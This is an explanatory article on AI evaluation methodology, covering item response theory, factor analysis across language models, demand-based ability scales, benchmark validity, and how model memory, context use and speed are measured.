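*Item response theory* (IRT) allows questions to differ. In its common form with a single ability, the chance that a model with ability θ answers question *i* correctly is

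P(right) = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The *difficulty* bᵢ is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering item i correctly. The *discrimination* aᵢ controls how sharply that chance rises with ability.

Suppose a test has four questions, all of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. One model gets only the first two right, and another gets only the last two right, so both score 50%. The usual estimate of a model's ability is the θ that makes its answers most probable. Writing xᵢ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that θ satisfies

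Σ aᵢxᵢ = Σ aᵢσ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

For these questions the right-hand side is 4σ(2θ) + σ(0.5θ). The left-hand side is 4 for the first model and 1 for the second, so their estimated abilities are about +0.86 and −0.86. The second model's estimate is lower because it missed the two questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. It answered correctly only the two questions where ability makes little difference.

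With only four questions, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.93, so luck could easily explain the gap. If the same pattern held over 100 questions, the standard error would fall to about 0.19, and the models would clearly differ in ability despite their equal scores.

If all the discriminations are equal, they cancel from both sides of the equation and only the total number of right answers matters, so equal totals give equal ability estimates. The *Rasch model*, a version of IRT, makes this assumption. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives the sufficiency of the total score as one reason for the model's special status in measurement theory.

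Evaluators usually estimate discriminations from the answers of many models, so one model's estimated ability depends partly on how the others did. A question might have a low discrimination because it is badly written, or because it needs a skill that has little to do with the rest of the test. In the second case, the −0.86 penalises a model for having an unusual strength.

*Cognitive diagnostic models* handle this by replacing the single ability with a list of skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. A researcher first decides which skills each question needs. In an example from Jo and Wilson, working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. One version of the theory requires all the listed skills for a question, while another accepts any one of them, for questions with several routes to the answer. In both versions,

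P(right) = 1 − sᵢ if the model has the skills it needs, and gᵢ if it does not

The *slip* probability sᵢ allows for careless mistakes, and the *guess* probability gᵢ allows for luck and shortcuts.

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, half of which need skill A and half skill B. The slip probability is 10%, and the guess probability is 25% because each question has four options.

| Skills the model has | Expected right, 50 questions on A | Expected right, 50 questions on B | Expected total |
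|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 45 | 12.5 | 57.5 |
| Only B | 12.5 | 45 | 57.5 |
| Both | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Neither | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The first two models share only their total. A few answers are enough to tell them apart, because a model that has skill A is 3.6 times as likely to answer an A question correctly as one that lacks it, and a model that lacks the skill is 7.5 times as likely to answer wrongly. Four right answers and one wrong one are therefore about 22 times as likely from a model that has the skill.

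These inferences depend on the researcher's list of which questions need which skill. If the researcher mislabelled half the questions in each group, each model's expected score would be 28.75 out of 50 on the questions labelled A and the same on those labelled B. The models would look identical again, and each would seem to have partly mastered both skills.

Real skill lists can be much longer. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimates 35 mathematical abilities, each on a continuous scale, and uses them to predict answers to new questions. The categories come from cognitive theory and knowledge of mathematics. Accurate predictions would show that they are useful, but a model's internal processing might still be organized quite differently.

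### How the theory changes the result

Jo and Wilson applied these theories to seven openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using eight tasks with each question phrased in several ways. Classical test theory and IRT mostly ranked the models in the same order, though IRT separated some models more clearly and needed fewer questions. One Qwen model was equally accurate at finding words from a given category and at detecting sarcasm, but its estimated ability under IRT was higher on the first task because those questions were harder.

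The skill-based estimates were more sensitive to the researchers' assumptions. In the cognitive diagnostic model, poor film recommendations could lower only the estimate of a skill called social reasoning. Jo and Wilson also tried a network that included world knowledge and allowed skills to depend on one another. Because missing knowledge could explain some of the bad recommendations in this network, its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Both sets of estimates came from the same answers, which could not establish on their own which list of skills was right.

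Every version assumes that error is random, which causes problems. In Jo and Wilson's longer sum for AI systems, phrasing, settings and context each shift the score in a consistent direction. The same people usually write a whole benchmark in much the same style, so a model that performs badly with that style may lose marks throughout. The shifts from phrasing would cancel over a long benchmark if each question's wording were drawn independently from all the natural ways of asking it.

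Errors can also depend on ability, contrary to classical test theory. In Hu and Frank's experiments, for example, extra demands tended to lower smaller models' performance more. IRT and cognitive diagnostic models also assume that once an AI model's ability or skills are fixed, its answers to different questions are independent. A shared style or answer format breaks this assumption and makes the calculated margins of error too small. Asking each question in many ways helps, but nobody knows the true range of natural phrasings, so the evaluator still has to choose which to include.

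### A general factor across models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that would explain the correlations. With one general factor *g*, the score on test *j*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

zⱼ = λⱼg + uⱼ

where the *loading* λⱼ is the strength of the link and uⱼ is specific to that test. If the specific parts are independent, the correlation between tests *j* and *k* is λⱼλₖ. Correlations between human tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

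Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did the same analysis with models instead of people. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

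Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but a statistical model with that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model that fitted acceptably had a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined.

The correlation among models was stronger partly because the tests were long. Longer tests contain less random error, and the average correlation fell to 0.63 among tests with 52 or fewer questions. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, whereas human test batteries include spatial puzzles, memory span and processing speed. But even the verbal parts of a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow choice of tests probably does not explain the whole difference.

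The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and most of the improvement came below about 10 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac compare this correlation to the link between neurons and intelligence in animals. But developers also tend to train larger models more, so the correlation does not show that size was the cause.

It is also unclear whether the factor reflects problem-solving ability or how much a model has already learned. Ilić and Gignac chose the name "artificial general ability" partly to leave this open. They mention IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but was designed for that show and would probably have done badly at reasoning tests. If some developers trained their models on more school and university material, those models would do better on most of the 12 tests, and a general factor would appear. Better problem-solving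 would produce the same correlations, so factor analysis cannot separate the two explanations. Chollet's comparison of how much training each system needs to learn something new would be more informative.

### One number for every model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the idea of a single ability to practical use. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

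score = σ(α(C − D))

This resembles IRT, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method is meant to compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks.

The units are arbitrary, with zero set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy reading test by current standards. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula would predict scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

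A single number for a model's capability predicts its benchmark scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Capability was also closely related to how long a software task could take a human before models became unreliable at it.

The number leaves out any pattern of strengths and weaknesses, as well as speed and price. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A separate analysis of much the same data found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The method also uses each benchmark's average and ignores individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence. From balanced tests like the one above, the method could not distinguish the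 model with only skill A from the model with only skill B.

### What a factor describes

It is tempting to imagine the general factor as a component inside each model, like an engine that drives all its answers. A simple invented case shows why that does not follow. Suppose every system contains two networks that share no parts, one for mathematics and one for history. Each developer spends a similar amount on both networks, but some developers spend much more than others. Write the two scores as

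mathematics = T + u, history = T + v

where T reflects the developer's budget and u and v are unrelated. If T has a variance of 3 and u and v each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though no system has a general part.

Suppose an evaluator studies only developers with the same budget. T no longer varies, so the correlation falls to zero and the factor disappears, even though nothing inside the remaining systems has changed.

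Factor analysis would also miss a component that was identical in every model, even if all the models' answers relied on it, because it would contribute nothing to the differences between models. Researchers could find it by disabling it and seeing whether all the scores fell.

A factor describes how a particular group of models varies. It can suggest where to look for a shared mechanism, but it doesn't locate one. Because factors depend on the group, adding new models can change them, which is a practical nuisance when the models change every few months.

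### Rating what the questions demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to avoid this dependence by rating the questions in advance. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. GPT-4o used the written criteria to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

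They then tested 15 models. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand, using only questions that demanded no more on any other scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

The same example shows how performance differs from ability. The model answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

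That shows the estimate does not depend on the mix of difficulties. A fresh set of level-5 questions could still give a different success rate if the ratings miss something that makes a question hard. The fitted curves include an artificial point at level 20, where success is zero, and this point carries half the total weight. Ability estimates near or above 5, where there are few real questions, may depend considerably on it.

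In the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use the ratings to explain contradictory claims about reasoning. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that supposedly tested mathematical reasoning. The first, GSM8K, consists of school problems with low demands, and the last consists of olympiad problems with high demands. The third, GPQA, demands less reasoning than the second but also requires scientific knowledge. The disagreement over whether the model "can reason" was therefore partly about which test to use.

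Demand ratings might also help to detect memorised answers. The first of the invented chemistry systems had stored the answers to 73 questions. If it was as likely to have stored the answer to a hard question as to an easy one, its success rate would be the same at every level of demand, whereas a system that works out its answers should do worse as the demands rise. This difference would disappear if easy questions were more common in the training data.

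The ratings can predict individual answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model and measured how often it assigned a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. In the 2025 version, the predictors averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model that the researchers trained to make predictions from the text of each question also averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, but 0.79 for new tasks.

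Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the method predicts the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B with about 88% accuracy, even on unfamiliar tasks. That figure closely matches the 2025 results of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. Those results measure how well the predictor orders pairs of questions, not the percentage of its predictions that were correct, so the summary probably overstates how well the method works on new material.

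### Checking what a benchmark measures

All of these methods use benchmark answers, but many benchmarks come with little evidence of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

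Bean and colleagues discuss mathematics questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, if a reasoning benchmark requires certain facts, the evaluator should first check whether the model knows them.

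The pattern of answers can reveal some of these problems. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute released in September 2026, uses a form of IRT with several abilities:

P(right) = σ(aᵢ₁θ₁ + aᵢ₂θ₂ + … − bᵢ)

Each question has its own discrimination for each ability. Ai2 fitted the model to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about what the benchmarks were for. Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it identified as safety and general reasoning, and found the same two each time it repeated the analysis.

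BBQ, a test of social bias, was much more closely associated with reasoning than with safety. One of its questions concerns a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a ride, and answering it requires keeping track of who did what. Most questions in HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, were associated with safety, but its requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less so.

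People chose the labels "safety" and "general reasoning", and the two dimensions partly reflect the choice of ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks. Different values for the abilities and discriminations can also produce the same predictions, just as networks with the same outputs can differ inside. Multiplying the abilities by any reversible transformation Q, and the discriminations by a matching inverse, leaves every predicted answer unchanged. An analyst needs a further rule to choose the axes, so finding that two dimensions fit the data does not establish that models contain two corresponding mechanisms.

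*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a simpler method on 134 models and eight benchmarks. It estimates one ability per benchmark, then runs a factor analysis on the estimates. This works only if no question depends on two abilities at once, and Ai2's findings about BBQ make that doubtful for some safety tests.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checks benchmarks against one another. Tests that measure the same thing should rank models more similarly than tests that measure different things. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable.

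BBQ again ranked models more like a reasoning test than like the other bias tests, so two teams using different methods reached the same conclusion. Its questions make that conclusion plausible. In one of them, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

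In some comparisons across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A factor might therefore reflect something like skill at multiple-choice questions.

Scores on reasoning tests and knowledge tests correlated with each other about as strongly as scores within each group did, and one shared ability predicted the answers nearly as well as two. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to write out their reasoning improved reasoning even in small models. These results are compatible. If most of the stronger models in a sample are better at both, the two abilities look like one, but they can be distinguished in a sample that includes small models with reasoning training.

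The method can detect a real difference between abilities when the models tested vary in a way that reveals it. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and that a single ability poorly predicted results on those two kinds of test. The study did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing other concepts, so some of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge tests may arise because newer or larger models are better at nearly everything.

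### Whether prediction is enough

Many engineers would reply that a benchmark only has to pick out better systems or predict how they will do in use, even if it doesn't measure a well-defined ability. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012 when a neural network easily beat its rivals. Its interviewee, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, studies why benchmarks have driven progress despite their flaws.

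Jo and Wilson accept that predicting real-world results matters and that simple scores are useful for quick comparisons. They argue that such scores should come with an explicit theory of capability, particularly when people use them outside the setting they were designed for.

In the example of skills A and B, a total of 57.5 predicts both models' results equally well on any similar test with the same balance of questions. But a company whose work needs only skill A would get 90% from one model and 25% from the other. It could discover this with a trial of both models on its own work, without any theory of what lies inside them. A skill-based analysis would let it predict the difference before running the trial, provided the skill labels were right.

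Prediction is therefore enough for a buyer whose future tasks resemble the tests, and the single capability number is often a reasonable first guide, but someone who wants to know which internal enabler produced the result needs more. Researchers disagree about whether that question is useful for machines. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful for AI systems" and leave them out of their scales. Ilić and Gignac see their absence from current benchmarks as a gap, and suggest that a model's context window might serve as a rough stand-in for short-term memory.

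## Measuring memory

Ilić and Gignac suggested that a context window could stand in for short-term memory, which is only part of what people mean by a machine's memory. Pothos and Widdows wrote in August 2025 that chatbots exceed people in memory as well as speed. Two months later, another group gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, zero out of ten for long-term memory storage. Both judgements are defensible because a system can have plenty of one kind of memory and none of another. A language model's parameters hold what it learned in training, its context window holds the text it is working on, and the system around it may or may not keep anything from one session to the next.

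### How much the parameters can store

A model can produce text that it never stored. If it gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, it may have memorised them or calculated them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by training small language models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

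Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, recording one token takes 11 bits and recording a sequence takes 704. After training, the model gives sequence *i* some probability pᵢ, and a standard compression method can use that probability to encode the sequence in about −log₂ pᵢ bits. The saving is what the model has stored:

stored bits = Σ (704 + log₂ pᵢ)

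A model that gives every token an equal chance has stored nothing about a sequence, and one that predicts the whole sequence with certainty has stored all 704 bits. Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

The result was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 for models that used 16 bits of computer memory for each parameter and 3.83 for models that used 32, so doubling the size of the file added less than a tenth to the capacity. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimate gives

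8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model can't have stored most of it word for word.

The 3.6 gigabytes is an extrapolation, because the largest network in the random-data experiments had only 20 million parameters. The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and a different family of networks, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, which would give the 8-billion-parameter model a capacity of 0.8 gigabytes. The method can also underestimate capacity, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

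### Why capacity is not usable knowledge

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 random sequences perfectly. If it trains on 10,000 sequences, it can store an average of about 360 of the 704 bits in each. If it spreads that storage evenly, it gives each correct token a probability of about 1 in 40, which is far better than the 1 in 2,048 from guessing but almost useless for reciting a sequence. The measured capacity is the same in both cases.

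Morris and colleagues found something similar with real text. In some cases they could tell very accurately which passages a model had trained on, even though the model never completed a passage correctly from its first 32 tokens. The model had stored information about the passages that was detectable in its probabilities but not in its completions.

A model can also give correct answers that it has not stored. A rule for addition takes up less space than a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and it covers more cases. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on a small amount of text mostly memorised individual passages. Once the text exceeded the models' capacity, the models began to do better on new text, perhaps because they had to use the same stored information for several passages to save space. With the largest sets of text, the models completed passages from their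 training data no more often than passages that were not in that data, so correct completions were not evidence of memorisation.

Capacity is also a poor guide to how easily a model learns something new. Training ran for a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each, so a model with 4 million sequences to learn saw each one about 500 times, whereas a person who needs to remember a new colleague's name usually hears it once or twice. To find out whether a model holds a particular fact in usable form, an evaluator has to question the model or probe its internal activity.

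### The advertised window and the useful one

In March 2026 several developers offered models with advertised context windows of a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares three of these models on MRCR, a test in which a long conversation contains eight identical requests and the model must retrieve a particular one, such as the fifth. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens.

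The best models have since improved a great deal. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-needle test, over the same range used for GPT-5.4's score. Not all cheaper models have kept up. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the budget model Luna comes close to the flagship model Sol on most tests but scores 41.3% on MRCR, compared with Sol's 91.5%. A buyer who compared them only on tests with short prompts would miss this difference.

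Finding one item is also easier than combining many. In GraphWalks, the model has to trace links between points, using a list that fills the window. Agentpedia, a website that summarised Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at following links outward from a starting point when the list took up 256,000 tokens, and 79.4 when it took up a million. The same model scored 97.5 at a million tokens on an easier version, in which it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one. A figure for the useful length of a window therefore has to come with a description of the task.

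### Old values that get in the way

Outdated information, like length, can make a context hard to use. Suppose a patient's record gives a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Someone who wants the latest reading has to ignore the first two. Psychologists call the disruption from earlier items *proactive interference*, and people who resist it well tend to have a large working memory.

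In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models for the same effect. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and asked for the last word listed under each. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of that number, so going from 4 updates to 40 lowered accuracy by about as many points as going from 40 to 400. Most wrong answers were earlier words from the same category, although models given many updates also answered with words that had never appeared. Telling the models to forget the earlier words helped very little.

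More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the stream fixed and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick scored almost perfectly with two categories and below 5% with all 46, so input length can't be the whole explanation. The test does not fully isolate interference, because a model that reports 46 words also has to write a longer answer and keep its place in it.

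Among 30 openly available models, larger ones resisted interference better, while the length of the context window made no detectable difference. Size and window length together explained only about a quarter of the variation in resistance. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of this analysis because most of them took too long to finish, so these findings may not apply to the models people now use for difficult work.

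*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to the attention mechanism. Every earlier token takes part in every attention calculation, and nothing removes outdated ones. Old values could therefore interfere, but a network can avoid this by learning to give outdated tokens almost no weight. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% suggests that recent models have learned to do this for eight competing items, but it doesn't show whether they could do it for 400.

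### Keeping a running total

In interference tests, the model has to report a value written somewhere in the text. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, instead had the model work out a value that the text doesn't state. In one problem, Leo starts with 15 points, gets 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and later another 3. The model has to give his final total, 12, in at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room to write out intermediate steps.

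| Condition, 18 models | Correct |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic step | 84.9% |
| 3 updates | 44.4% |
| 3 to 7 updates | 31.7% |
| 100 updates | 0.8% |
| 3 to 7 updates, with written steps | 88.0% |

The models' scores varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, solved 56 of the 60 problems with three to seven updates, while Llama-3.3-70B solved 31. Some models failed because they did not keep to the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran into the 16-token limit on all 140 of the longer problems, so its score on those is not evidence about its memory. But format explained few of the failures at 100 updates, where 329 of the 360 answers contained a single number, as instructed, and 326 of those numbers were wrong.

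Llama-3.3-70B answered 53 of 60 questions correctly when the updates affected only people the question did not ask about, but only 4 of 60 when they affected the people in the question. It could usually find a starting value in a crowded list but rarely applied the changes correctly. GPT-5.2 answered all 60 correctly in both cases. Across the 18 models, accuracy was 90.0% on tasks that simply replaced one value with another, such as a new colour or location, and 34.1% on tasks that required keeping count of meetings.

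This may not be a test of memory at all. A person who hears the updates read aloud has to remember the running total, but a model has the whole list in its context window and could add up the relevant changes at the end. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the final answers whether a model keeps a running total or adds up the changes at the end. A model that answers immediately also gets very few forward passes, so it may run out of computation before memory becomes the limit. Writing out the steps helps with both, as pencil and paper would help a person.

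In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found failures on lists too short for storage to be the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong letter 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four. Qwen3.5-9B was nearly perfect at counting the items in a list. With lists of 20, it found an item by its position from the start 83.9% of the time, but by its position from the end only 16.1% of the time.

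Reasoning and training reduced that weakness in some models. On 20-letter lists, letting a larger Qwen model reason before answering raised its average from 63% to 94%, though the two smallest models gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of finding items by position. Its score on a separate test of reading list positions in computer code rose from 32.2% to 70.8%. The model's context window stayed the same size, so an evaluator who saw only the original score might have wrongly concluded that its memory was too small.

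### Ten abilities and a zero

The zero for GPT-5 comes from *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they assess it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. They score ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analysis.

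| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The ten abilities describe how people differ, and a machine's abilities may not divide up in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in AI, and they weighted the ten equally partly to avoid assuming the same correlations.

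GPT-5's score of 4 for working memory is easy to misread, because the model got full marks for text, as GPT-4 had, and lost points only on sounds, images and video. The text tasks were easy, such as adding a number to a short list and then reversing the list, so a model could pass them and still fail at Hou and colleagues' hundred updates.

The storage tests are stricter. The evaluator presents information, gives the system 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then asks about the information in a new session with external tools turned off. The system might have to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, repeat a phone number, or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned earlier. In one test, a user mentions a change in weight and a week later asks for a calculation that depends on it, and the system has to use the new weight without a reminder.

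Retrieval is a separate ability from storage because a system may store something and still fail to recall it accurately. GPT-5 earned its 4 points for retrieval by generating ideas and words quickly, and earned none for avoiding invented facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but adding up ten scores lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. They point out that a system with no long-term storage could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

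These scores date from October 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer systems are clearly better at long tasks. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. It isn't clear how the storage tests should treat such notes. If they count as an external tool, the evaluator has to remove them, and a system that relies on them could still score zero.

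### Strengths that stand in for missing memory

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *capability contortions* for cases where a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. They give two main examples. A developer who wants a system to know a company's code can put all of it into the context window at the start of every session, using the window in place of long-term storage. Developers can also connect the system to a search engine to reduce invented facts, which makes up for unreliable retrieval from the parameters.

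They object that these arrangements make a system look more general than it is. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation and can overload the attention mechanism, and they expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Search finds documents but does not give the system a memory of its own experiences. The results from 2026 weaken the complaint about rereading, because the best models now retrieve items reliably from much longer texts, but a million tokens is still a limit.

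An invented example shows how to detect the substitution. A building firm has a year of records, about 800,000 tokens. One system loads them all into its context window every morning. The other was trained overnight on each day's records and starts each morning with an empty window. Both answer 90 out of 100 questions about the year correctly.

| Further test | Rereading system | Retaining system |
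|---|---|---|
| New session without the records | Can only guess | Still answers about 90 |
| A supplier's phone number changed this morning | Gives the new number | Gives the old number until it trains again |
| Exact wording of a clause from March | Can copy it | May recall only the gist |
| Three years of records | Too long for a million-token window | Depends on capacity and on whether new learning has displaced old |
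| The firm deletes a customer's file | Loses the information | May still reveal it |

Neither system is better on every row. The rereading system is easier to correct, so a firm with a legal duty to delete personal data might prefer it. It also costs more to use. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens. At that price, loading the records would cost $8 a session, unless the provider discounted text it had already processed.

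A system that retains what it learns needs somewhere to store it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that developers can train while leaving the original model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of at least 2 bits per parameter in an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an adapter with 20 million parameters could store 5 megabytes. At about four characters per token, the firm's records would take up a little over 3 megabytes as plain text, so they would fit. But the measurement came after as many as 16,000 training steps on random data. It does not establish that an adapter could learn a fact from one mention, or keep that fact while learning a year's worth of others.

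The first test in the table can also mislead. Suppose a third system writes a summary of the records every evening and reads it the next morning. It would answer many of the questions in a new session without the records, even though its parameters had never changed. To distinguish it from the retaining system, the evaluator has to remove the summary as well.

### Whether a notebook counts

Defenders of the third system would say that its notes are part of it. People rely on diaries and filing cabinets, and an office with good files would not have a worse memory if its staff forgot the details. Google DeepMind's case for testing whole systems supports this view.

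Willison reports a result on ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 successor to Chollet's puzzle test, that shows how much such memory can matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. The same model scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with an OpenAI harness that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The difference came from the harness, and the saved reasoning is the most likely cause.

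Counting notes as part of the system makes sense for claims about a product, but less so for claims about the model or about learning. Notes contain only what the system wrote down, and it has to read them back through a context window, where old entries can interfere with new ones. A phone number or the rules of a cipher fit easily into a note, but the improvement a chess player gets from a thousand games is much harder to write down. A system that stored every game would still have to work out how to use them.

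An evaluator can test the system with and without its notes and report both scores. The score with notes predicts how the product will perform for users who keep them on, and the difference between the scores shows how much of that performance depends on the notes. A system that scores zero without notes, as GPT-5 did for storage, may still use them to remember a customer's address for years, but anyone who moves the model to different software will have to transfer the notes too.

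## Measuring speed and the computation behind an answer

Speed, like working memory, is one of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues took from human testing. Psychologists treat people's response time as a sign of the mental processing behind an answer. If two people both say that 17 × 6 is 102, but one takes two seconds and the other takes twenty, the first probably remembered the answer or calculates more fluently.

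A widely used model, which the psychometrician Wim van der Linden published in 2007, gives the time T that person *j* takes on question *i* as

log Tᵢⱼ = τᵢ − κᵢζⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here τᵢ reflects how long the question usually takes, ζⱼ is the person's speed, κᵢ is how much speed matters on that question, and εᵢⱼ is random variation. Suppose a question usually takes 60 seconds and its κ is 1. Someone with a ζ of 0 will typically take 60 seconds, and someone with a ζ of 0.69 will take 30. On another 60-second question with a κ of 0.5, the faster person will take about 42. Researchers often fit this formula together with an item response theory model and allow speed to correlate with ability, so they can learn from response times as well as from right and wrong answers.

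Jo and Wilson argue that this reasoning fails for most AI systems, because the delay depends mainly on the chips, the network and *batching* (processing several users' requests together). The same model may take twice as long at a busy hour even though it reaches its answer in the same way. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties partly for this reason.

Some systems do decide how much to write before answering, and this can vary with the difficulty of the question. For these, Jo and Wilson suggest letting T stand for the number of reasoning tokens or arithmetic operations, or for the delay after a correction:

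log Tᵢⱼ = τᵢ + κᵢζⱼ + β·Zᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

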